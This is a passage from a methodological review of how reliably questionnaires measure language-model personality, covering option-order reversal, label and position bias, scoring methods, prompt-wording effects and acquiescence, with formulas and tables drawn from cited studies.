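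The test compares only the most probable options, so it does not quite establish Song and colleagues' conclusion that the models could not take the meaning of the statements into account. A statement can change the probabilities without changing which option is most probable. If "Very Accurate" has a probability of 0.60 for the blank and 0.55 for "Worry about things", the recorded answer is the same even though the statement has had some effect.

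The next step was to remove the bias by dividing each option's probability by its probability for the blank, and then rescaling so that the results add up to 1:

$$q(o) = \frac{P(o \mid \text{statement})\,/\,P(o \mid \text{blank})}{\sum_{o'} P(o' \mid \text{statement})\,/\,P(o' \mid \text{blank})}$$

The corrected answer is the option whose probability the statement raised by the largest factor. Here is an invented example.

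| Option | Blank | With the statement | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very Accurate | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Moderately Accurate | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Neither Accurate Nor Inaccurate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Moderately Inaccurate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Very Inaccurate | 0.05 | 0.10 | 2.00 |

The corrected answer is "Very Inaccurate", although the model still assigns "Very Accurate" more than five times the probability. The correction can reveal a real effect of the statement, but it also magnifies noise, because an option that had a low probability for the blank needs only a small absolute increase to become the corrected answer.

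After the correction, the models used a wider range of options, which shows that the probabilities had depended on the statement. But the symmetry disappeared. OPT-13B chose "Moderately Accurate" for 70 per cent of the items in the usual order and 23 per cent in the reversed one, while "Neither Accurate Nor Inaccurate" rose from 8 to 58 per cent. At least half of its 989 answers must have changed. Its average extraversion score barely reflected these changes, moving only from 3.02 to 3.07.

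Song and colleagues conclude from these results that human self-report tests are unsuitable for language models in general. The evidence doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because the models they tested had not been trained to answer questions, let alone questions about themselves. A model trained as an assistant might do better.

### ChatGPT and Llama 2

Gupta and colleagues ran the test on ChatGPT and the chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They also tried base models, but these tended to continue the questionnaire with more questions. GPT-4 and Google's PaLM returned refusals. The four remaining models rated the 300 IPIP-NEO items with almost no randomness in their replies.

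The prompts came from three earlier studies. The letter prompt lists options from "(A). Very Accurate" to "(E). Very Inaccurate". The number prompt runs from "1 = Very much like me" to "5 = Not like me at all". The bare-scale prompt asks for a number, "with 1 being agree and 5 being disagree", without listing options. Each prompt also had a reversed version.

Gupta and colleagues compared two versions by applying the Mann-Whitney U test to the sixty item scores each version produced for a trait. The test pairs every score in one set with every score in the other, 3,600 pairs in all, and counts how often the first set's score is higher, with ties counting half. If the two sets come from the same distribution, the count should be near 1,800. They treated a difference as statistically significant if chance would produce a count as far from 1,800 as the one observed less than 5 per cent of the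 time.

Each model went through 30 such tests. Half of them compared different prompts with each other, and the other half concerned the reversals.

| Model | Significant, of 30 | Different prompts, of 15 | Reversals, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 29 | 14 or 15 | 14 or 15 |
| Llama 2 70B | 19 | 11 | 8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 26 | 15 | 11 |
| Llama 2 7B | 24 | 11 | 13 |

Only the last column is evidence about option order, though people often cite the totals out of 30. Even that column doesn't test option order alone, because the bare-scale prompt swaps the meaning of the numbers, which also affects how humans answer.

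### Problems in the ChatGPT and Llama 2 results

The 2023 preprint describes the reversal comparisons in two incompatible ways. One passage describes comparing each prompt with its own reversed version, which would test the effect of option order. The passage on statistics instead lists comparisons among the three reversed prompts, such as the reversed letter prompt against the reversed number prompt. Those comparisons would test the effect of prompt wording again, not option order.

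The published averages and standard deviations make it possible to work out which description is right. For two averages $m_1$ and $m_2$ with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, each based on sixty items, a rough test is

$$z = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{(s_1^2 + s_2^2)/60}}$$

with any value beyond ±1.96 counted as significant. If each prompt is compared with its own reverse, this gives 14, 8, 11 and 12 significant results for the four models in the table's order, almost exactly the reported figures. Comparing the reversed prompts with each other gives 11, 9, 11 and 11. ChatGPT's total of 29 would then be out of reach, because it needs at least 14. The reported counts therefore almost certainly do concern reversal, and the passage on statistics describes them wrongly.

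A more serious problem is that some scores hardly vary. With the reversed letter prompt, ChatGPT scored between 3.93 and 4.05 on all five traits, and Llama 2 13B scored between 3.92 and 4.00. Llama 2 13B averaged 4.00 on neuroticism with a standard deviation of zero, so all sixty items scored exactly 4.

That is hard to reconcile with reverse-keyed scoring. A model that chose "Moderately Accurate" for every item would earn 4 points on forward-keyed items and 2 on reverse-keyed ones, giving a standard deviation of at least 0.8 if a fifth or more of the items are reverse-keyed. To earn 4 points on every item, it would have to agree moderately with every statement describing an anxious person, disagree moderately with every statement describing a calm one, and be nearly as consistent on the other four traits. A simpler explanation is that the points on reverse-keyed items were never reversed,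 and the model chose "Moderately Accurate" almost every time.

If so, the published figures are average levels of agreement, not trait scores. ChatGPT's apparent neuroticism score of 4.27 with the usual letter prompt means only that it agreed with most of the neuroticism items. The evidence about order would still hold, and might even be clearer, because balanced keys would no longer cancel a general shift towards agreement. But the figures would no longer support the claim that *personality scores* changed significantly.

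Two of the most dramatic reversals also have a suspicious pattern. In both, the averages from the two versions add up to about 6.

| Trait | ChatGPT, bare scale: usual + reversed | Llama 2 13B, number prompt: usual + reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 2.57 + 3.60 = 6.17 | 2.11 + 3.81 = 5.92 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.53 + 3.53 = 6.06 | 2.48 + 3.60 = 6.08 |
| Extraversion | 2.47 + 3.60 = 6.07 | 2.68 + 3.41 = 6.09 |
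| Agreeableness | 2.68 + 3.22 = 5.90 | 3.04 + 2.92 = 5.96 |
| Neuroticism | 2.52 + 3.55 = 6.07 | 2.47 + 3.55 = 6.02 |

GPT-NeoX-20B's scores also add up to about 6, because it kept choosing the same letter after the letters had changed meaning. ChatGPT and Llama 2 13B may have done the same with numbers, typing similar ones in both versions regardless of what they meant. But a perfectly symmetric model would also produce pairs that add up to 6 if the researchers forgot to convert the numbers in one direction, so the averages can't show whether a model ignored the scale or was scored wrongly.

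The letter prompt provides the safest evidence, since it shows neither this pattern nor a change in what a number means. Twelve of its 20 reversals are significant by the rough test above: four of five traits for ChatGPT, one for Llama 2 70B, two for Llama 2 13B and all five for Llama 2 7B. The size of the score changes varied just as much. On neuroticism, Llama 2 7B fell from 3.83 to 2.58, while Llama 2 70B rose from 4.15 to 4.22. Option order therefore affected chat models, but "29 out of 30" is a poor summary because the size of the effect depended heavily on the model.

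### Why an item-by-item comparison is better

Both sets of sixty scores come from the same sixty statements, but the Mann-Whitney test treats the sets as if they came from unrelated items. This discards most of the information the experiment could provide.

Changes that cancel out across items therefore go unnoticed, even if every answer has moved from one end of the scale to the other.

The test can also miss a small shift even when every score that changes moves in the same direction. Suppose twelve of the sixty items each drop by one point and the rest don't change. The average falls by 0.2. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1.2, $z$ is only about 0.9, far from significant. A paired test uses the probability that all twelve changed items would move in the same direction by chance, which is $2 \times (1/2)^{12}$, or about 1 in 2,000.

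To judge how far a score can be trusted, it is more useful to measure what share of answers changed when the options were reversed, and by how much, than to count statistically significant differences. Several later studies report figures of this kind.

### Reversal results since 2024

Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, tested eight models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Reversing the options changed 62 per cent of the answers on both the Big Five Inventory and the IPIP-NEO. Paraphrasing the items changed only 23 and 25 per cent, respectively. A model that picked among five options at random would change its answer 80 per cent of the time, so these models were closer to random choice than to symmetry.

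GPT-4-Turbo, a stronger model, did better on a harder test. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LMLPA*, gave it the 44-item Big Five Inventory with the randomness turned off. They changed the scale from "5 = Very much like me" to "1 = Very much like me", which swaps what the numbers mean as well as the direction. Sixteen of the 44 answers (36 per cent) changed.

They also calculated Cohen's weighted kappa, which takes account of how far each answer moved and of how much agreement chance would produce:

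$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, e_{ij}}$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is the share of items with answer $i$ in one version and $j$ in the other, $e_{ij}$ is the share expected if the two sets of answers were unrelated, and the weight $w_{ij}$ grows with the distance between $i$ and $j$. Identical answers give 1, and chance agreement gives 0. GPT-4-Turbo scored 0.401, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.175 to 0.626. The agreement was clearly better than chance, so Zheng and colleagues' description of the answers as "statistically inconsistent" is misleading. But the agreement was too weak to treat the two versions as interchangeable, and the estimate is rough because there were only 44 items.

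The cleanest reversal test covers attitudes rather than the Big Five. Jung, Lutz and colleagues gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, morality and racism in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025). Their reversed scale runs from "5: strongly agree" down to "1: strongly disagree", so each number keeps its meaning and only the listing order changes. They presented every item separately, ran each test five times, and counted the answers that stayed the same. The table shows nine of the models.

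| Model | Sexism, unchanged | Morality, unchanged | Racism, unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 54% | 47% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19% | 45% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27% | 40% | 28% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 91% | 48% | 65% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 71% | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 78% | 47% | 55% |
| Mistral Large 123B | 79% | 69% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84% | 59% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 62% | 70% |
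| *Average of all 17* | *65%* | *58%* | *62%* |

Small models were the least consistent, but larger models were not always more consistent than smaller ones. Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion parameters was barely more consistent on morality than the version with 7 billion. The racism questionnaire has only eight items, so a single changed answer moves a run's result by 12.5 percentage points.

Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 86 per cent of its answers on sexism when the options were reversed, but only 62 per cent on morality. This may be because its training taught it to reject sexist statements firmly, whereas the morality items have no such obvious answer. If so, the high figure reflects a strong reaction to sexist statements more than a general resistance to option order. Most Big Five items probably also lack an obvious answer, though these data don't show that.

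Jung and colleagues compare all these figures with an ideal of 100 per cent, reasoning that option order barely affects people. That ideal is too strict, since individual people often change their answers when asked the same question again. The models also replied with their normal degree of randomness, so some answers would have changed without any reversal. A fairer baseline comes from the same study, where replacing "Your answer:" with "Your answer?" left at least 75 per cent of the answers unchanged for most models. The averages of 58 to 65 per cent are also below this baseline, so reversal itself has an effect, but the gap is much smaller than the gap from 100 per cent.

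The newest models in any of these tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, date from 2025 and were tested only on attitude questionnaires. Their results and GPT-4-Turbo's cannot replace a reversal test of a Big Five questionnaire on the frontier models of late 2026. Anyone who reports a personality score for one of those frontier models would need to run the reversal on it and publish the answers item by item.

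## Why models favour certain positions, labels and wordings

Reversing the options can show that a model's answers depend on the format, but not on which part of it. When "Very Accurate" moves from the top of the list to the bottom, its letter also changes from A to E. The model might favour a particular letter or position, or it might fail to connect the letters with the words beside them.

### Symbol binding

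Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, introduced the term "symbol binding" for the ability to connect each answer option with its label. In one of their examples, GPT-3 had to choose between pizza, lollipops and French beans. It gave "A" the highest probability both when A stood for pizza and when A stood for French beans.

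Their test keeps the letters fixed and shuffles the option texts under them in every possible order. For each question with $n$ options, they find the text that the model picks most often and calculate

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\text{number of orders in which the model picks that text}}{n!}$$

Four options can be arranged in 24 orders. A model that picks the same text in every order scores 100 per cent, while one that always answers "A" scores 6/24, or 25 per cent, because each text is labelled A in six of the orders.

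On 100 school science questions, GPT-2 scored close to 25 per cent. GPT-3 scored about half as high as the largest versions of Codex and InstructGPT. OpenAI made both by training GPT-3 further, Codex on computer code and InstructGPT on following instructions. A smaller InstructGPT also scored near 25 per cent, so the extra training seems to help only when the model is large enough.

The test suits personality questionnaires because it doesn't require a correct answer. But like the reversal test, it cannot detect a model that answers "Very Accurate" to every statement, so a high score shows only that the letters are not the problem. A low score is still a good reason to distrust lettered answers.

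### A letter or a place in the list

Shuffling the answer texts under fixed letters cannot separate a preference for "A" from a preference for the first option, because A always comes first. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) ran two experiments to separate label bias from position bias, using 20 models and exam questions with known answers. The combined effect of the two biases could be large. Moving every correct answer to A raised the accuracy of the 30-billion-parameter Llama from 53 to 68 per cent, and moving them all to D lowered it to 41 per cent.

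One experiment shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C. A preference for a letter should survive this, but a preference for a position should not show up as a preference for any letter. The other experiment removed the letters and had the model choose among the options' text, which leaves position, but not letter, as a possible source of bias. Both measured bias by how much a model's success rate varied with the letter or position of the correct answer, expressed as a standard deviation in percentage points. The table shows GPT-3.5 Turbo's results.

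| Version of the question | General knowledge (MMLU) | School science (ARC) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual letters | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| Shuffled letters | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| No letters | 1.0 | 0.6 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's bias came mostly from the option letters. But the 30-billion-parameter Llama model still had a pronounced bias when the letters were removed, and the bias of two Llama 2 models rose slightly on both tests, perhaps because their preferences for letters and positions had partly cancelled out. Without letters, Zheng and colleagues had to compare the probabilities of whole options for the open models, instead of the probabilities of single letters, so the change in bias may partly reflect the new method.

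Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by varying each option's letter and position independently. A question about sex, for example, could list "A. Male, B. Female", "B. Male, A. Female", "A. Female, B. Male" or "B. Female, A. Male". The base models tested showed both biases on most questions, and the preference for "A" tended to be stronger than the preference for the first option, especially in small models.

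The researchers suspected that models favour "A" partly because it is a common first word in English sentences. When they replaced the label "B" with "I", which starts sentences even more often, small models favoured "I" instead. They then tried letters with more similar frequencies, such as R, S and N. Label bias became somewhat less common but position bias grew, so choosing neutral labels may only replace one bias with the other.

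### How a choice becomes a letter

Recent work suggests that models choose an option and produce its letter in separate steps. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) studied Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B as they answered four-option science questions. They trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to predict which option the model would choose.

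The probes could identify the winning option as soon as the model had processed the full list. To test whether they were detecting its position or its letter, the researchers reassigned the letters without moving the texts. Immediately after the list, the same probes still identified the winning option's position but no longer its letter. The letter became detectable only near the point where the model produces its answer.

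A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, so Wong and colleagues also copied the relevant part of the activations from one run into another. Copying it right after the list barely affected the output, while copying it at the last token before the answer strongly changed which letter the model favoured. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), by Wiegreffe and colleagues, had already found that components in the middle layers are important for predicting the letter.

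Format could interfere at either step. A preference for a position could affect the comparison of the options, and a preference for a letter could affect the lookup afterwards. This is only a plausible reading, since Wong and colleagues measured neither bias and their questions had correct answers, which personality items lack. They did find that Llama's internal representation of the labels mostly followed their order in the list, while Qwen's mixed that order with alphabetical order. If this mixture affects answers, the two biases will be harder to separate in some models than in others.

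### What remains after adjusting for order and labels

In their main experiment, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues asked how much of a model's answer survives once the biases are gone. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. The questions cover facts such as a person's sex, health insurance and employment. For a question with $k$ options and answer probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_k$, they calculated the normalised entropy

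$$H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log p_i$$

which is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when all options are equally likely. Among Americans it varies widely. Answers about sex split almost evenly, while most people answer "no" when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. A base model's entropy was much the same for every question.

The researchers then averaged each model's answers over many orders of the options, so that letter and position could no longer favour any one option. For base models of every size, the entropy rose to about 1 on every question, and little of their apparent opinions remained.

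A personality questionnaire answered in this way would average about 3 on every trait. I am extrapolating from census questions, but the prediction fits the results Song and colleagues got when they gave base models personality items with lettered options.

Instruction-tuned models kept more variation in entropy between questions after the adjustment, so the content had some effect on their answers. Their answers were still closer to an even split than to the US population's answers. GPT-4 came closest to the population, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only six of the 25 questions. For personality measurement, the variation between questions matters more than the distance from the census, because a model can have dispositions without resembling Americans.

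The near-even answers also mislead comparisons with people. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models seemed to best represent whichever groups gave the most evenly spread answers. A researcher who matches a model to the most similar human personality profile could be misled in the same way.

### Dividing out a label's advantage

Averaging over orders takes several prompts for every item. A cheaper method estimates each label's advantage from a few items and removes it from the rest. As in the correction that followed the blank-statement test of 2023, the researcher divides each observed probability by a prior and rescales the results. Here the prior is the probability that a label would get regardless of the text beside it. Zheng and colleagues estimate it from permuted prompts instead of a blank one. They take the geometric mean of the probability of each label $d_i$ over a set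 $\mathcal{I}$ of orders and rescale the means to add up to 1:

$$P_{\text{prior}}(d_i) \propto \Big(\prod_{I \in \mathcal{I}} P(d_i \mid \text{item in order } I)\Big)^{1/|\mathcal{I}|}$$

Each option's text must appear with each label equally often so that the effects of the texts cancel out. With five options, five orders are enough if each new order takes the previous one and moves its top option to the bottom.

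In an invented example, a model answers the item "Start conversations" in each of the five orders and gives "A" probabilities of 0.47, 0.79, 0.64, 0.53 and 0.40. Their geometric mean is 0.55, which becomes 0.60 when the values for all the letters are rescaled to sum to 1. The table applies the correction to the usual order.

| Option | Label | Observed probability | Prior of the label | Observed ÷ prior | Corrected probability |
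|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very Accurate | A | 0.474 | 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.15 |
| Moderately Accurate | B | 0.316 | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.40 |
| Neither Accurate Nor Inaccurate | C | 0.105 | 0.10 | 1.1 | 0.20 |
| Moderately Inaccurate | D | 0.079 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.15 |
| Very Inaccurate | E | 0.026 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

The correction changes the recorded answer from "Very Accurate" (5 points) to "Moderately Accurate" (4 points). "A" had the highest probability only because the model strongly favours "A" to begin with.

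The correction also removes position bias as long as the letters stay in their usual places, because A's advantage then includes the advantage of coming first. Zheng and colleagues found that the correction mostly changed answers in which the model had low confidence. Personality items may therefore be especially prone to these biases, because no option is correct and there may be little basis for choosing one.

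Dividing by a prior cannot add information about disposition that the model's answers lack. If a model always answers "A", the permuted prompts give A a prior of nearly 1, and the corrected probabilities have no real basis. The permuted version also cannot remove a preference for an option's wording. If a model favours "Very Accurate" under every letter, the method treats that preference as the model's true belief because it follows the text. The correction therefore does not remove a tendency to agree with every statement.

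The method also assumes that a label's advantage and a text's appeal are independent factors that multiply, and that the label's advantage stays the same when the texts are reordered. A model that favours "A" only when A labels a flattering answer violates both assumptions. Correcting the letter probabilities may also be irrelevant if the model would not have begun its reply with a letter.

### When the first token disagrees with the written answer

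Chat models often start a reply with something other than an option. Suppose a model's next token is "Sure" with a probability of 0.90, "C" with 0.04 and "A" with 0.02. A researcher who compares only the letters records C, although the model had only a 6 per cent chance of starting its reply with either letter. If the model writes a full reply, it may write "Sure, I would choose A", because it recalculates the probability of "A" after the words "Sure, I would choose".

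In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the option favoured by a model's first-token probabilities with its written answer, using six chat models and 414 questions about public issues. The two disagreed in 66 per cent of cases for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, but in only 13 per cent for the 70-billion-parameter version. Refusals explained part of the gap, since the smaller model declined to answer about half the questions while its first-token probabilities could still favour an option.

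Examples in the prompt caused another kind of mismatch. For the largest Llama 2, the first-token method recorded C about 85 per cent of the time when the instructions included a sample question ending in "Answer: C", compared with 32 per cent when they had no sample and told the model to start with a single letter. The written answers were spread more evenly, so the sample had mainly shifted the first token.

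In five of the six models, written answers also changed less when the options moved. Some of that stability may come from refusals, because a model that refuses in every order is perfectly consistent. But Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern on exam questions in *Look at the Text*. For the two models whose first-token and written answers disagreed more than half the time, the written answers showed less bias than the first-token answers, even after the prior correction was applied to the first-token answers.

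These findings support Hua, Tang and colleagues, who argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that common scoring methods, such as comparing token probabilities or requiring an exact match, make models look more sensitive to prompts than they are. For a direct comparison, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, in *Survey Response Generation* (2025), asked ten open models to predict how people described to them would answer political questions. The answer options appeared with and without labels, in the usual and the reversed order. The table gives the agreement between these versions as Fleiss's kappa, which uses the same scale as Cohen's kappa but can compare more than two versions.

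| How the researchers read the answer | 1–3B models | 7–8B models | 32–70B models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| First token, restricted to the options | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| Generated choice, restricted to the options | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Free reply, which the model then classifies | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

The largest models showed poor or fairly good agreement depending on the method. The reply is therefore a serious objection to first-token results from these models, but a weaker one for the smallest models, which were inconsistent under every method. Models may also predict votes more consistently than they answer personality questions, because a description such as "a strong Republican" strongly suggests a vote.

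### Prompt wording compared with the persona

A change in the prompt may shift an answer, but this matters little if the trait shifts it far more. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in one experiment in *The Unsampled Truth*. Each of 13 open models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, answered the Big Five Inventory and a Dark Triad questionnaire as five different personas. The researchers wrote or borrowed five supposedly equivalent versions each of the persona's wording, the task instruction, the item's wording and the option labels. Combining all of these with the five personas gave $5^5 = 3{,}125$ prompts for each item.

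They compared the resulting answer probabilities using the Wasserstein distance, which is the least amount of probability, multiplied by the distance it must travel, that turns one distribution into the other. On a five-point scale,

$$W_1(P,Q) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} \big|F_P(k) - F_Q(k)\big|$$

where $F(k)$ is the total probability of the first $k$ options. Moving half of the probability from "agree" to "strongly agree" gives a distance of 0.5. For the same persona and item, equivalent prompts on the Big Five Inventory produced answers that lay 0.50 to 1.05 points apart on average, depending on the model. In most models, changing the instruction or the labels moved the answers further than rewording the persona or the item.

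To compare these changes with the effect of the persona, Schwager and colleagues calculated $R^2_k$, the share of the total variation that each component $k$ explains by itself. The artifact share is

$$\text{artifact share} = \frac{\sum_{k \in A} R^2_k}{\sum_{k \in A} R^2_k + R^2_{\text{persona}}}$$

where $A$ contains the four components that should make no difference. The share exceeded 50 per cent for many Big Five items, including some in the 14-billion-parameter models. For the Dark Triad, the median item's share was between 80 and 100 per cent in most models.

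The artifact share can pass the 50 per cent line even when the persona matters far more than any other single component, because the formula compares the sum of four components with the persona alone. If each of the four explained 6 per cent of the variation and the persona explained 20 per cent, the artifact share would be 24/44, or 55 per cent. The result also depends on the personas. One describes a 28-year-old who enjoys street photography, yoga and late-night coding, details that have little bearing on many Big Five items. Personas with more clearly defined personalities would probably lower the artifact share.

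The instructions are not quite equivalent either. One tells the model to "respond in a way that matches your description", while others only ask for a rating. Part of the effect that the researchers attribute to wording may therefore come from a legitimate reminder to play the persona. This objection doesn't apply to the labels, because replacing 1–5 with A–E has nothing to do with personality.

Schwager and colleagues read the answers from token probabilities, so the reply about scoring methods applies to their results too, but it cannot explain all of them. Qwen3 8B put only about 0.1 per cent of its probability on tokens outside the permitted options, such as "Sure" or the start of a refusal, yet its Big Five answers differed by 0.63 points on average between equivalent prompts. The experiment did not test reversed options or large proprietary models.

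### Question order, conversation history and reasoning

In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (the PERSIST study), Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) extend the evidence to much larger models and to written answers. They collected over 2 million responses from 25 open models with 1 to 685 billion parameters, using the same two questionnaires but shuffling the questions, not the answer options. In the basic test, each model answered the questions one at a time in a single conversation, in 250 random orders and with the randomness of its replies minimised.

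For each item, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of the model's ratings across the 250 orders. Larger models varied less, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale. A model that rates an item 4 in 90% of orders and 5 in the rest has a standard deviation of 0.3.

That is modest variation for a single item, and if the changes were independent, they would largely cancel out in a trait score. But they may not be independent, because an early answer can push several later ones in the same direction. Some items may also vary much more than the average.

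Tosato and colleagues presented paraphrased questionnaire items both with the conversation history and alone. With the history, answers varied more in the 19 models below 50 billion parameters and less in the four larger models. The larger models may have been more consistent only because they continued the pattern of their earlier ratings.

Even the largest models' answers depended on how the items were phrased. The researchers prepared 100 rewordings of each item and compared the resulting variation in answers with the variation from shuffling alone. The four largest models varied more when the wording changed, while the smaller ones showed no reliable difference.

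Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering generally gave more variable ratings, including two Claude models added for this experiment. In most of the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 models, reasoning also made the model more confident in each answer. The ratings may have varied more partly because the researchers turned up the randomness for this comparison. A model that produces only a number has one chance to diverge between runs, whereas a model that writes a long argument has hundreds, and each version of the argument can lead to a different rating.

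Tosato and colleagues also tested whether the ratings were unstable because the questionnaires ask about human lives. They rewrote the items to suit a language model, for example changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects". The ratings varied about as much as before.

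## Agreement regardless of content, and what reverse-keyed items reveal

A model that answers "Very Accurate" to every statement passes a test that reverses the order of the options, and correcting for any preference for one option letter does not change its answers. Survey researchers call a tendency to agree regardless of content "acquiescence" or "yea-saying", and the opposite tendency "nay-saying". People acquiesce too. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate of about 10 per cent for the size of the effect in surveys, and mentions that people may be reluctant to contradict whoever wrote the questionnaire.

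A test with only forward-keyed items cannot distinguish acquiescence from a trait, however many items it has. A sociable person and someone who agrees with everything answer differently only on reverse-keyed statements such as "Have little to say". In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2023) found that models often agree with both an item and its opposite, for instance that they are introverted and that they are extraverted.

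### Yes-or-no questions

Braun tested for acquiescence directly, using 7,602 two-option questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. The questions came from nine tasks, such as deciding whether a contract clause is valid or void. Five models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, answered each question in five phrasings:

- What kind of clause is this, valid or void?
- Is this clause valid?
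- Do you agree that this clause is valid?
- Don't you agree that this clause is valid?
- Do you disagree that this clause is valid?

An acquiescent model should choose "valid" more often when asked whether it agrees than when it sees both options. In English, all five models instead answered "no" to the "agree" question more often than they had chosen the equivalent option in the neutral phrasing. The increase ranged from 21 to 187 per cent if the "don't you agree" version is included. Four of the five also seemed to answer "no" more often to the "disagree" question. Braun concluded that models favour the word "no", whether it signals agreement or disagreement. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

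The published counts do not support this conclusion for the "disagree" question. There, "no" means that the clause is valid, but Braun compares the number of "no" answers with the number of "void" answers in the neutral phrasing. Comparing it with the number of "valid" answers reverses the result for all five models. GPT-4o, for example, answered "valid" 2,129 times in the neutral phrasing but gave the equivalent "no" only 1,476 times.

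The neutral phrasing is also a doubtful baseline, because it always listed the same option first. A preference for the first option would raise the baseline rate of choosing that option, so every other phrasing would seem to shift answers towards the second.

Comparing the "agree" and "disagree" questions avoids both problems. A respondent who answers by content says "yes" to exactly one of the two, so half of the answers to the pair should be "yes". The table gives the shares for the 3,394 English questions, calculated from Braun's counts.

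| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree…?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree…?" | "Yes" to both questions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | 63% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | 60% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 49% |

By this measure, four models lean towards "yes" and GPT-4o leans neither way. In Polish all five lean towards "yes", while in German the direction differs between models. These figures still come from one prompt per phrasing and from legal questions with correct answers, so they are weak evidence about personality items. But they do show why measuring acquiescence requires pairs of questions on which answering by content and answering from bias would produce different answers.

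### Separating the trait from the bias

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, apply this idea to personality tests. They model respondent $i$'s raw answer to item $j$ as

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ is the respondent's trait, $b_i$ is the response bias (positive for yea-saying, negative for nay-saying) and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. The key $k_j$ is $+1$ for a forward-keyed item and $-1$ for a reverse-keyed one, so the trait moves answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, while the bias moves them in the same direction.

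Averaged over many items, the noise largely disappears. The mean raw answers to the forward-keyed items, $F_i$, and to the reverse-keyed items, $R_i$, are then

$$F_i = \theta_i + b_i \qquad R_i = 2m - \theta_i + b_i$$

Solving these equations gives an estimate of the trait from half the difference between the two means, and an estimate of the bias from half their sum:

$$\hat\theta_i = m + \frac{F_i - R_i}{2} \qquad \hat b_i = \frac{F_i + R_i}{2} - m$$

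Suppose a model answers an extraversion test on a five-point scale, with a forward mean of 4.2 and a reverse mean of 3.8. It agrees that it starts conversations and nearly as strongly that it has little to say. The estimates are

$$\hat\theta = 3 + \frac{4.2 - 3.8}{2} = 3.2 \qquad \hat b = \frac{4.2 + 3.8}{2} - 3 = +1.0$$

The model looks very extraverted if a researcher uses only the forward-keyed items, where it scores 4.2, but introverted on the reverse-keyed items alone, where it scores 6 − 3.8 = 2.2. A balanced test gives 3.2. A researcher could obtain any score between 2.2 and 4.2 by choosing the mixture of items, without changing any of the model's answers.

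### Fifty-six models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues gave the 300-item IPIP-NEO to 56 instruction-tuned models: 46 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and ten proprietary ones. Each model answered every item in a fresh chat with the randomness turned off. The researchers treated each model as one respondent and compared the models' answers with those of 20,993 people from Johnson's archive.

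They then calculated the correlation $r$ between the forward and reverse means across respondents. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with a high forward mean have a low reverse mean, and $r$ is negative. If they differ mainly in bias, both means rise and fall together, and $r$ is positive. Writing $\sigma_\theta^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ for the variances of the trait and the bias, and assuming that the two are independent,

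$$r = \frac{\sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_\theta^2} \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2} = \frac{1 + r}{2}$$

The second expression is the bias share, the proportion of the systematic differences between respondents that comes from bias. The table shows each trait's correlations and the bias shares calculated from them.

| Trait | Correlation, models | Bias share, models | Correlation, people | Bias share, people |
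|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | 87% | −0.73 | 14% |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | 82% | −0.74 | 13% |
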